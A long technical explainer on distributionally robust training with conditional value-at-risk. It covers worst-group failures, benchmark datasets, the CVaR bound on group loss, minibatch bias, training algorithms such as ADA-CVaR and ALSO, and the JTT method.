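# Distributionally Robust Training with Conditional Value-at-Risk: Protecting the Worst Group, and When the Protection Fails on New Populations

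## Why a model with good average accuracy can fail one group

Distributionally robust training is a family of methods for training machine-learning models to work even on people or cases that differ from the training data. One of the simplest uses conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Instead of minimising the average error over all training examples, the developer minimises it over the fraction with the highest error, such as the worst tenth. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to record which group each example belongs to. It addresses a common failure. A speech recogniser can have high overall accuracy because it transcribes most callers almost perfectly, yet garble speakers with a minority accent.

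### What an average leaves out

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's prediction is on one example. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is one minus the accuracy, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Developers usually train on a smoother substitute and keep the zero-one loss for testing. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), seeks the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Every example has the same weight, so a group's weight in the average is proportional to its size.

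Suppose that 95 of every 100 training examples come from a majority group and 5 from a minority. A lopsided model classifies 98% of the majority and 40% of the minority correctly, for an overall accuracy of 95.1%. A more even model classifies 94% and 90% correctly, for 93.8% overall. Minimising the average error selects the lopsided model, even though it is 50 points less accurate on the minority and only 4 points more accurate on the majority, because one point of accuracy on the majority raises the average as much as 19 points on the minority.

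Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any predefined group. It is 40% for the lopsided model and 90% for the even one. A worst-group collapse occurs when accuracy on one group falls far below the average, as it does for the lopsided model.

How the average weights each group matters only when no single model is best for every group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example. A model must output a single number for two groups of users, whose true values are −1 and +1, and the loss is the distance from the true value. If 90% of users have a true value of −1, answering −1 gives the lowest average loss. The majority's loss is then 0, the minority's is 2, and the average is 0.2. Answering 0 would halve the worst loss but raise the average to 1. More data would not help, because one number cannot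 suit both groups.

Even flexible models can raise their average accuracy by relying on a shortcut that works for most cases. One example is TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which is a network pretrained on many tables that predicts a new row from labelled rows supplied with it. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated cases with a hidden yes-or-no attribute and a yes-or-no label. One visible feature tracked the attribute closely, and another tracked the label loosely. The attribute and the label agreed in 90% of the training cases, which made two majority groups of 45% each and two minority groups of 5% each. In the test data, each group made up 25%. Over 50 runs, TabPFN's mean group accuracy, which weights the four groups equally, was about 66%, but its worst-group accuracy was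 about 31%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The data contained enough information for a rule that served the minority better. The simulation's settings imply that a rule using only the label-tracking feature would be right about 80% of the time in every group, but this is a poor average for the training mixture. If the other feature revealed the attribute perfectly, the rule with the fewest errors on that mixture would classify about 98% of the majority cases and about 31% of the minority cases correctly, for an average near 92%. TabPFN's result is therefore close to what an ideal minimiser of the average error would produce. A developer who tested it on fresh data in the training proportions would probably have seen an accuracy of around 90% and missed the failure on the minority.

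Kim and colleagues also prove a general version for two groups, where a shortcut feature always matches the label in the first group and always contradicts it in the second. If the model that minimises average loss has equal losses on both groups when they are the same size, then raising the first group's share either widens the gap between those losses or leaves it unchanged.

### The datasets that recur

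Much of the evidence on CVaR training comes from a few public datasets. Four of them consist of images or text, and ERM leaves a gap between average and worst-group accuracy on all four. The accuracies in the table come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | ERM average accuracy | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
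| Waterbirds | Whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird | Bird type combined with background (water or land): 4 groups | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Whether a celebrity's hair is blond | Hair colour combined with gender: 4 groups | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Answer combined with presence of a negation word: 6 groups | 82.4% | 67.9% |
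| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Toxicity combined with mention of each of 8 demographic identities: 16 overlapping groups | 92.6% | 57.4% |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the artificial Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so perfect accuracy on that group would lift the average by about a third of a percentage point. The correlation in MultiNLI arose by accident because crowdworkers often used words such as "never" when writing contradictions. In the CivilComments training data, mentions of certain identities correlate with toxicity, so a classifier can wrongly flag harmless comments that mention them.

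Size alone does not pick out the worst group. In MultiNLI the smallest group pairs a negation word with a second sentence that does follow from the first, and ERM gets 80.4% of it right. It does worst, at 67.9%, where a negation word appears and the two sentences are neutral towards each other. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate four reasons why a model may serve a group badly:

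- a misleading correlation between an attribute and the label
- a rare attribute
- a rare label
- an attribute that is missing from the training data altogether

Several causes can operate at once. CelebA has few blond people and very few blond men, and a model trained with ERM classifies 89.1% of the blond women as blond but 47.2% of the blond men.

The ERM figures also depend on how the model is tuned. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues ran ERM to convergence with standard settings and measured 60.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 41.1% on the worst CelebA group, with averages of 97.3% and 94.8%.

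The other two datasets are tables of records about people. COMPAS, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, covers defendants screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, according to *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025). The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The dataset is small. *DORO* (2021), a paper on how outliers disturb robust training, uses 5,049 training cases and measures the worst accuracy among four demographic groups.

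ACS Income is far larger, with 1,664,500 people in the national version for 2018. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) drew it from the American Community Survey in *Retiring Adult*. A model predicts from ten features whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The data include people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least $100. Researchers choose their own groups. Kim and colleagues, for example, combine the income label with either race or sex, making four groups for each attribute. Each state has its own table, so a developer can train on one state and test on another.

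That choice of groups can hide a failure. Ding and colleagues built ACS Income to replace Adult, an older census dataset with the same $50,000 threshold. On Adult, a simple logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Almost everyone in those two groups earned less than $50,000 in the 1994 data, so a model could score well by predicting low incomes for them. When Kim and colleagues define groups by both demographic attributes and the income label on the same dataset, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy is 49%.

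### Three ways a population can change

A collapse in accuracy on a small group does more harm when the model moves from its source population, which supplied the training data, to a target population, where someone uses or tests it. The two populations can differ in several ways.

In subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. For example, a speech recogniser trained mainly on native speakers might be used in a city where half the callers are non-native speakers, with the same accents as the few non-native speakers in the training data. For two groups, the change in average accuracy is the change in the minority's share multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups. Kim and colleagues extend this relation to any number of groups. If the minority grows from 5% to 50%, the average accuracy of the lopsided model in the earlier example drops from 95.1% to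 69%, while that of the even model drops from 93.8% to 92%.

Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the relation between input and label. Hospitals stain tissue slides differently, so the same kind of tumour can look darker or pinker at one hospital than at another, but the correct label is still "tumour". *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, includes a dataset in which the developer trains on slides from some hospitals and tests on slides from another.

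In conditional shift, the relation between the inputs and the label changes. Of two people with the same age, schooling, occupation and working hours, one may earn more than $50,000 and the other less because wages are higher in one state than in the other. A model that correctly captures the relation in the first state is then wrong about the second, however evenly it treats groups in the first. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy and fairness measures changed unpredictably, in either direction, when an income model was moved between states.

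Subpopulation shift and conditional shift can overlap. In the TabPFN simulation, only the group proportions change, but the feature that tracks the attribute helps predict the label in the training data and carries no information about it in the balanced test data. This subpopulation shift looks like a conditional shift to a developer who cannot see the groups.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) treats the target population as unknown. The developer chooses a set of distributions that the model might face, called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set. Training then minimises the model's highest expected loss over that set. This can be pictured as a game in which one player chooses the model and an opponent, who has seen it, chooses the distribution from the set on which it does worst. ERM is the special case where the set contains only the training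 distribution.

Suppose the uncertainty set holds every mixture in which the minority makes up between 5% and 50%. The worst mixture for both models is the one with a 50% minority, where the lopsided model is 69% accurate and the even model is 92% accurate. Robust training therefore selects the even model, although its average accuracy is 1.3 points lower if the population never changes. If the set holds every possible mixture, the worst one consists entirely of the group that the model serves worse. Training against this larger set is called Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied, and it requires a group label on every training example.

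If training considers only a narrow set of distributions, it may leave out the population on which the model is used. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very wide set can produce overly pessimistic models, because training then accounts for implausible distributions. CVaR's set covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen fraction of the training distribution, including those that no one has identified.

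### From portfolios to users who leave

CVaR came from finance. Banks had long summarised risk by value-at-risk, a level of loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, such as 5%. CVaR is the average loss in that worst 5% of cases, which value-at-risk does not measure. A portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low value-at-risk too. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimise a portfolio's CVaR and calculate its value-at-risk at the same time, often with standard linear programming. They pointed out that the technique would also work outside finance. In machine learning, training examples replace market scenarios and model parameters replace holdings.

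The link to fairness came later. Zhai and colleagues credit Hashimoto and colleagues with first using DRO for subpopulation shift without predefined groups. Their version, χ²-DRO, limits the uncertainty set by statistical distance from the training distribution (the chi-squared divergence) rather than by subpopulation size. The motive was again that online services often do not know their users' demographics, or which demographics matter.

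Hashimoto and colleagues also argued that a small disparity can grow as a model is repeatedly retrained. Users whom a system serves badly tend to leave, so they supply less data for the next round of training. The retrained model then fits their group even less well, and more of them leave. In one of their models, the fraction of a group that leaves each round equals its error rate, while newcomers arrive at a constant rate. If two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers a round, a group with a steady 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users and a group with a steady 50% error rate settles at 2,000. Retraining makes this imbalance worse. In their simulation, two groups started at equal size with similarly high accuracy, but chance fluctuations were enough to make one start shrinking. After 500 rounds of ERM, that group supplied almost none of the data. With χ²-DRO, the minority group's accuracy held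 at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on crowdworkers, who retyped tweets in African-American English or Standard-American English using an autocomplete system, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation based on 1,000 responses, the robust system raised median satisfaction for the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the Standard-American English group. This is weaker evidence than a live deployment would give, because the researchers simulated departures from what participants said they would do and assigned each worker a dialect regardless of how that worker normally spoke.

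Hashimoto and colleagues considered their approach unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the worst-case group it protects may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. Later researchers nonetheless made COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, a standard test for such methods.

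## The CVaR objective, its guarantee and how it is trained

CVaR-DRO minimises a model's CVaR at level α, which is the average loss over the tail, the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. At α = 1, the tail is the whole dataset, so CVaR is the average loss that ERM minimises. As α shrinks, CVaR rises towards the largest single loss.

Ten examples are enough to follow the method from formula to training loop. Suppose a model has these losses:

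| Group | Share of the data | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.6, and seven of 0.1 | 0.29 |
| B | 20% | 2.0 and 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | | 0.47 |

At α = 0.2, the tail contains two examples, with losses of 2.0 and 1.6, so CVaR is 1.8. One example comes from each group, and the calculation does not use the group column.

### Three forms of the same number

CVaR is easiest to picture as the average loss over the tail, the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. If α times the number of examples N is not a whole number, the last example in the tail counts only in part. With N = 10 and α = 0.25, the tail contains 2.5 examples. The two highest losses get a weight of 0.4 each and the third gets 0.2, which makes CVaR 1.52.

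The reweighting form connects CVaR to DRO. ERM gives every example a weight of 1/N. Suppose an opponent can redistribute that weight, provided the weights still sum to one and no example gets more than 1/α times its original weight. CVaR is the highest weighted average loss the opponent can reach. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same limit as an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution Q whose density ratio dQ/dP to the training distribution P is at most 1/α.

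In the example, each weight starts at 0.1 and the cap is 0.5. The opponent maximizes the average by giving the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then the next highest, until all the weight is assigned. That puts 0.5 on the loss of 2.0 and 0.5 on the loss of 1.6, for an average of 1.8. The result always equals the tail average, because exactly αN examples at the cap use up all the weight.

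The threshold form is the one that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced for portfolios:

CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) × the average of max(0, loss − t) ]

Only the part of each loss above the threshold t enters the average. For ten examples and α = 0.2, the expression in brackets is t plus half the total excess.

| t | Losses above t | Total excess | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
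| 0.1 | 2.0, 1.6, 0.4 | 3.7 | 1.95 |
| 0.4 | 2.0, 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.80 |
| 1.0 | 2.0, 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.80 |
| 2.0 | none | 0 | 2.00 |

The minimum is 1.8, as it should be. Raising t by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts half of it from the second term for each loss above t. This lowers the total when three losses are above t, raises it when only one is, and leaves it unchanged when two are, so the expression is flat between 0.4 and 1.6. In general, the best t is the value-at-risk, the threshold with a fraction α of the losses above it.

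The threshold and reweighting forms always agree. For any t and any reweighting that the cap allows, the weighted average loss equals t plus the weighted average of (loss − t). Replacing the negative differences with zero and then raising every weight to its cap never lowers this sum, and the result is the threshold expression. So for every t, the threshold expression is at least as large as the loss under any allowed reweighting. The two are equal when t is at the edge of the tail and the opponent chooses its best weights, because examples above t already have the full weight and examples below t have none, so neither step changes the sum.

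The threshold form is useful because it turns a search over N weights into a search over one extra number. For a fixed t, the objective is an ordinary average over examples, which standard training software can handle. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole expression is jointly convex in the parameters and t. Convexity rules out poor local minima, but the losses of deep networks are not convex.

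### A bound for every group that is large enough

The case for CVaR-DRO rests on the theorem that any group making up at least a fraction α of the data has an average loss no higher than the CVaR.

To prove it, take a group with share p, where p is at least α, and consider the distribution that contains only this group's members, in their usual proportions. This distribution multiplies each member's weight by 1/p and sets everyone else's to zero. The opponent may choose it because 1/p is at most 1/α. The average loss under this distribution is the group's average loss. CVaR is the highest average loss over all the distributions the opponent may choose, so it is at least the group's average loss.

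The proof does not depend on who belongs to the group, so the bound holds simultaneously for groups defined by sex, dialect or an unrecorded attribute, even if they overlap. The only condition is that each group is large enough. The bound can fail for smaller groups. For instance, the single worst example, treated as a group, has a 10% share and a loss of 2.0, which is above the CVaR of 1.8.

The theorem bounds group B's average loss at 1.8, while the actual average is 1.2. Group A's one hard case causes the entire gap. The opponent puts a weight of 0.5 on that case, which has a loss of 1.6, instead of on B's member with a loss of 0.4, and this adds 0.5 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. If A's hard case had a loss of 0.1 like A's other members, the tail would be exactly group B and CVaR would be 1.2.

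This slack affects what training does, because the optimiser lowers the bound and has no direct view of the group. Two hypothetical changes to the model show how far they can come apart:

- The loss on B's easier case falls from 0.4 to 0. Group B's average improves from 1.2 to 1.0, but CVaR stays at 1.8, so training has no reason to make this change.
- The loss on A's hard case falls from 1.6 to 1.0, while the loss on B's hard case rises from 2.0 to 2.3. CVaR improves from 1.8 to 1.65, so training favours the change, although group B's average has worsened from 1.2 to 1.35.

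The theorem holds in both cases, since 1.35 is still below 1.65. But CVaR can fall without the worst-off group improving. How often this happens on real data depends on which examples are in the tail, including outliers such as mislabelled cases.

The theorem also applies only to the distribution used to compute the CVaR. It is exact for the training set, but applying it to the population behind that set introduces sampling error, which is larger for smaller tails. Curi and colleagues bound this error for losses between 0 and 1 and a finite set of candidate models. Their bound is proportional to 1/(α√N), so at α = 0.1 it takes 100 times as many examples to make the bound as small as it is for the plain average. A different target population raises further questions that more data from the source cannot settle.

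### The looser bound from χ²-DRO

χ²-DRO, the method that Hashimoto and colleagues tested on crowdworkers, gives the opponent a different set to choose from. No cap applies to individual weights. Instead, the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, defined as half the average of (dQ/dP − 1)², must not exceed a radius ρ. The opponent can load a great deal of weight onto a few examples if it leaves most of the others roughly alone.

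CVaR also differs from χ²-DRO in weighting every example above the threshold equally. In χ²-DRO, the worst-case weights grow in proportion to how far a loss exceeds a threshold, as Levy and colleagues show, so an extreme loss counts for more than a moderately high one. When ρ is small enough, the χ²-DRO objective reduces to the average loss plus √(2ρ × the variance of the losses), according to *DORO*. A small radius therefore penalises variation across all the losses, not just those in the tail.

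*DORO* also shows that, with ρ set to ½(1/α − 1)², the worst group's average loss is at most CVaR, and CVaR is at most the χ²-DRO objective. The second inequality holds because the χ² set contains all of CVaR's reweightings, and the maximum over a larger set is at least as high. CVaR's cap keeps the density ratio between 0 and 1/α, so for α up to one half the ratio differs from 1 by at most 1/α − 1, and half the average squared difference is at most ρ.

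In the ten-point example, this formula gives ρ = 8. The most extreme reweighting, which puts all the weight on one example, has a divergence of 4.5, so the set contains every possible reweighting. The χ²-DRO objective is therefore the largest loss, 2.0. For group B, whose average loss is 1.2, the CVaR bound is 1.8 and the χ² bound is 2.0.

Much of that extra looseness comes from using a larger radius than necessary. A group with share α has a divergence of exactly ½(1/α − 1) from the whole population, which is 2 in the example. With ρ = 2, the set still contains all of CVaR's reweightings, and the worst-case loss is 1.81. So any radius that covers every possible group of share α gives a bound at least as high as CVaR, though a carefully chosen radius can bring it close.

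### From a bound on loss to a bound on errors

People who worry about a worst-group collapse usually care about accuracy, and the theorem is about loss. For a classifier the usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In binary classification the model is wrong when that probability is below one half, so every mistake costs at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Correct answers cost at least zero. A group's average loss is therefore at least 0.693 times its error rate, which gives:

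error rate of any group with share at least α ≤ CVaR / 0.693

Guaranteeing 80% accuracy in every such group requires a CVaR below 0.139. Above 0.693, the formula allows an error rate of more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the ten-point model's losses are cross-entropy losses, it gets eight of the ten cases right, including seven of the eight in group A and one of the two in group B. But its CVaR is 1.8, so the formula guarantees no level of accuracy for either group.

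The bound can also be loose when a model makes no mistakes. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 is never wrong, but its loss is 0.673 on every case, so the bound guarantees only that its error rate is at most 97%.

A classifier that ignores its input and gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 on every example, and so a CVaR of 0.693 at every α. By the CVaR criterion, this useless model is better than the ten-point model, which is 80% accurate. CVaR penalises large losses, and a model can avoid them by keeping its predicted probabilities near one half. Curi and colleagues saw this happen when they minimised the threshold form directly on classification tasks. Their models had low CVaR and poor accuracy because the predicted probabilities were close to uniform.

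### Training on minibatches

Computing the exact tail means evaluating every training example before each update. Large models instead train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, and the simplest form of CVaR-DRO applies the definition to each one:

1. Draw n examples at random and compute the model's loss on each.
2. Sort the losses and keep the highest αn, counting the last example in part if αn is not a whole number.
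3. Average the gradients of the examples that remain, and use that average to update the model.

With batches of 100 and α = 0.2, each update uses the 20 examples in the batch with the highest losses. This tail changes as the model learns, since an example drops out once its loss is low. Training this way takes three extra lines of code with the PyTorch package that Levy and colleagues released.

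The CVaR of a batch is too low on average, and this bias is never upward. Some batches contain few hard cases, so easy ones fill up their tails. Other batches contain more hard cases than the tail has room for, and the surplus goes unused, so the two kinds of batch do not balance out. The threshold form leads to the same conclusion, because the best t is chosen separately for each batch, whereas the true CVaR requires a single t for all of them.

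For the ten-point example, the average over all possible batches (drawn with replacement) can be worked out exactly:

| Batch size n | αn | Average batch CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.66 |
| True CVaR | | 1.80 |

When αn is 1 or less, each update uses only the highest loss in the batch, whatever the value of α. With a batch of one, the method is therefore identical to ERM. With batches of 32, lowering α from 0.03 to 0.001 to protect a much smaller group changes nothing. Taking the highest of 32 random draws gives an example, on average, at most 32 times its original weight, while CVaR at α = 0.001 would allow 1,000 times.

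Levy and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and B the bias is at most a constant times B/√(αn). To prove that this rate is the best possible, they use a case in which a fraction α of the examples have a loss of B and the rest have none, so the true CVaR is B. When α is small and αn = 1, about 37% of batches contain no example with loss B, and the average batch CVaR is only 0.63B. At αn = 10 it is about 0.87B. If the losses are spread smoothly around the edge of the tail, the bias falls faster, in proportion to 1/n. The ten-point example has a jump there, from 1.6 down to 0.4, and its bias shrinks slowly.

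In practice, the bias in batch CVaR does less damage than these figures suggest. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. At small batch sizes, batch CVaR was far below the true CVaR, as the theory predicts. Yet the models that minimised it also came close to minimising the true CVaR, and in most settings the shortfall was small once batches were larger than 10. This is possibly because the bias is nearly the same for every model, so it shifts the objective without much changing which model minimises it. The exception was the digits with α = 0.02 and batches of 10, where the models performed much like ERM. This is consistent with the theory, since αn was only 0.2.

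Minibatches also reduced computation. On ImageNet, with α = 0.1, getting within 2% of the lowest CVaR took 245 passes through the data when each step used the full dataset, and 9 when each step used a batch of 500. On the digits, the figures were 1,035 and 115.

The gains over ERM were clearer in loss than in accuracy. Across CVaR and two versions of χ²-DRO, the loss on the worst digit subgroup, usually typed nines, was 17.5% to 27% lower than with ERM. Average accuracy hardly changed, and worst-group accuracy rose only slightly. On ImageNet's ten worst classes, loss fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy rose by about 4 points, while average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about 1 point. Levy and colleagues used subgroup labels to tune the size of the uncertainty set, so these results apply to developers who have some group information. They conclude that the method is most likely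 to help where distinct subgroups exist and well-calibrated probabilities matter.

Levy and colleagues also tried an estimator that removes the bias. It usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one. It compares the CVaR gradient of the larger batch with those of its two halves, and uses the difference as a correction. For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within ε of the lowest CVaR grows as 1/(αε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case. In the experiments, however, the corrections were so noisy that ordinary minibatches of a sensible size reached a good solution sooner.

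### Moving the threshold during training

A developer can avoid sorting by using the threshold form and updating t along with the model. If an example's loss is above t, the optimiser takes a gradient step on that example, scaled by 1/α, and raises t. If the loss is below t, the optimiser leaves the model unchanged and lowers t slightly. This method has no minibatch bias because all batches share a single t.

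The weakness of this method is that its gradients are noisy. Curi and colleagues point out that only a fraction α of the examples in a random batch contribute to the gradient, and that the factor 1/α makes their contributions very large. With α = 0.01 and batches of 100, about 37% of batches would contain no example above the correct threshold, and in the others each useful gradient would be 100 times its normal size. In their deep-learning tests, Curi and colleagues had to cut the learning rate sharply to prevent numerical overflow. Levy and colleagues derive a bound on the computation this method needs that grows as 1/α², so halving α quadruples the bound. In their tests on the digits, the method was about equal to sorted minibatches at the larger values of α, but fell further behind as they reduced α from 0.02 to 0.0002.

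The threshold method's success can depend on the starting value of t. *Safe Start* (2026) minimises the CVaR of a portfolio in 500 steps with minibatches of 256. Gradient descent reached the best allocation only when it both reduced the variance of the gradients and started t far out in the tail, at twice the value-at-risk of an evenly split portfolio. Starting t at the mean loss failed because many losses then exceed t and the factor 1/α inflates all of them.

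Another option is to smooth the cut-off. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), which trains models whose predictions feed into an optimisation problem, multiplies each example's gradient by a weight that rises smoothly with its loss. The weight is one half at the threshold and approaches 1 far above it. Examples just below the threshold therefore still contribute, and a small change in the model no longer abruptly includes or excludes them. However, smoothing changes the objective, and heavy smoothing brings it closer to a plain average. The algorithm in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) adjusts the amount of smoothing as it runs. It also uses importance sampling, which draws influential examples more often and corrects for the extra draws.

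### Learning which examples to sample

All these methods are noisy because they draw examples uniformly and then discard most of them. Curi and colleagues designed ADA-CVaR, an algorithm that learns to draw the hard examples directly. It implements the game from the reweighting form, with a learner that updates the model and a sampler that chooses the training examples.

The sampler keeps a weight for each training example. The weights start equal, so training begins as ERM. At each step the sampler draws an example, and the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on it. The sampler then multiplies that example's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the ratio of its loss to the probability of having drawn it, so examples with high loss are drawn more often over time.

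Without a cap on the probabilities, this process could end with the sampler drawing the same example forever. CVaR caps each example's probability at 1/k, where k is the number of examples in the tail. Curi and colleagues enforce this cap by using a determinantal point process to turn the sampler's numbers into a probability distribution over subsets of k examples. An example's sampling probability is its chance of belonging to the subset, divided by k. Since that chance is at most 1, the sampling probability can't exceed 1/k.

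Because ADA-CVaR selects hard examples by sampling, their gradients need no factor of 1/α and stay the same size as in ERM. This made training much faster. In one image-classification test, ADA-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy in 7 passes through the data, compared with 9 for ERM and 21 for a smoothed version of the threshold method. The plain threshold method never got above 70%.

On eight small classification datasets, with α = 0.01, ADA-CVaR was about as accurate as ERM, had a much lower CVaR, and avoided the near-uniform predictions of the threshold method. Curi and colleagues then removed most of one class from each training set, reversing the class proportions, and left the test sets unchanged. With α = 0.1, ADA-CVaR had the highest test accuracy of the four methods compared. They suggest that the changing mixture of examples during training helps against moderate shifts, for which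 the exact worst case may be too pessimistic.

The theory behind ADA-CVaR is weaker than its results. Its guaranteed error bound shrinks as √(N log N / T), where N is the number of training examples and T is the number of steps, so it becomes informative only when there are more steps than examples. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can nearly solve a weighted training problem at each round, which can't be ensured for a deep network. Levy and colleagues add that the proof covers a version of the sampler that needs too much computation to run, and that the practical approximation has no proof of convergence. Still, a related method they built, which keeps a weight for every example, did better than their own sorted minibatches on the digits. They attribute this to the small number of digits that the model still got wrong, which makes hard cases easier to find than in the worst case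 the theory covers.

### An optimiser for deep networks

Most of these algorithms come from convex optimisation and use plain gradient steps, while deep-learning practice relies on adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALSO, an adaptive optimiser for distributionally robust training. ALSO updates the model with an Adam-style step while learning a weight for each example or each developer-defined group. The weights change gradually because a high loss early in training may only mean that the model has not learned much yet, and jumping straight to the worst-case weights would overreact to it. Feoktistov and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that ALSO converges to a point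 where the gradient of its objective is close to zero.

ALSO does not minimise CVaR, however. Instead of capping the weights its opponent can choose, it penalises them by λ times their Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, from their starting values. With one weight per example and equal starting weights, a group with share p has an average loss of at most the objective plus λ ln(1/p). This bound covers groups of every size but loosens gradually as they get smaller, whereas CVaR's bound applies in full down to a share of α.

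In one test, Feoktistov and colleagues merged the ten classes of an image dataset into two and made one up to 50 times as common as the other in training. On a balanced test set, ALSO outperformed ERM and several DRO methods, most clearly when the imbalance was 30 to 1 or more. They also tested the method on 14 tabular datasets, chosen for properties such as imbalance or a shift between training and test data. ALSO had the best mean score on 11 of them, mostly by small margins. On a dataset of California house prices, for example, its error was 0.450, against 0.460 for AdamW (a standard variant of Adam) with equal weights.

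The scores in the tabular comparison are averages over the whole test set, so they give no direct evidence about the worst group. They can still be used to check whether robust training helps in general when the test data differ from the training data. The method of Levy and colleagues, listed there as FastDRO, scored better than equally weighted AdamW on seven of the 14 datasets, worse on six and the same on one.

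## Which training examples end up in the tail

CVaR-DRO helps a minority group only while some of its members are in the tail. In the ten-point example, a hard case from the majority made up half the tail, and in real data, mislabelled examples can also displace minority examples from it.

### What the tail contained

While training image and text classifiers with CVaR-DRO, Liu and colleagues (2021) periodically counted how many examples in the tail belonged to the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest test accuracy under ERM. For each dataset, they used the α that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

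On Waterbirds, α was 0.2 and the worst group was waterbirds on land, which make up about 1% of the training images. Liu and colleagues report that this group's share of the tail ranged from 1% to 10%. The upper figure must be too high, because even if all 56 waterbirds on land were in the tail of 959 images, they would make up only 5.8% of it. When the share was at its lowest, the tail held about 20% of the group, no more than a random fifth of the dataset would hold.

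On CelebA, the tail held only 13% of the blond men, and examples from other groups filled the other 87% of it. CelebA should have suited the theory better, because the chosen α, 0.00852, was exactly the share of blond men in the training data, so the tail had room for all 1,387 of them and nothing else. On MultiNLI, where α was 0.5, the number of worst-group examples in the tail fell steadily during training.

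An example also leaves the tail once the model has learned it, so a low count does not prove failure. But on CelebA, the trained model misclassified more than a third of the blond men in the test set.

### JTT: choosing the hard examples once

Liu and colleagues made these measurements to explain why CVaR-DRO lagged behind their own method, JTT (Just Train Twice). JTT also gives extra weight to hard examples without group labels on the training data, but it has two separate stages:

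1. Train a classifier with ERM for a short time. The training examples that it gets wrong form the error set.
2. Train a new classifier on all the data, repeating each example in the error set many times.

Training of the first classifier has to stop early, because a large network can eventually fit every training example, which would leave the error set empty. Early in training, the network has usually learned the shortcut, such as using a water background to identify waterbirds, but still gets the exceptions wrong. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and less well outside that range.

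| Dataset | First-stage epochs | Copies of each error | Worst group's share of the data | Worst group's share of the error set | Share of the worst group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

These figures imply that the Waterbirds error set had about 257 images, of which 49 were waterbirds on land. Including 100 copies of each error-set image raises the group's share of the training data from 1.2% to about 16%, while CVaR-DRO with α = 0.2 can't raise it above 5.8%. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly smaller share of the error set than of the CVaR tail, but the error set was about ten times as large, so it contained nearly all of them.

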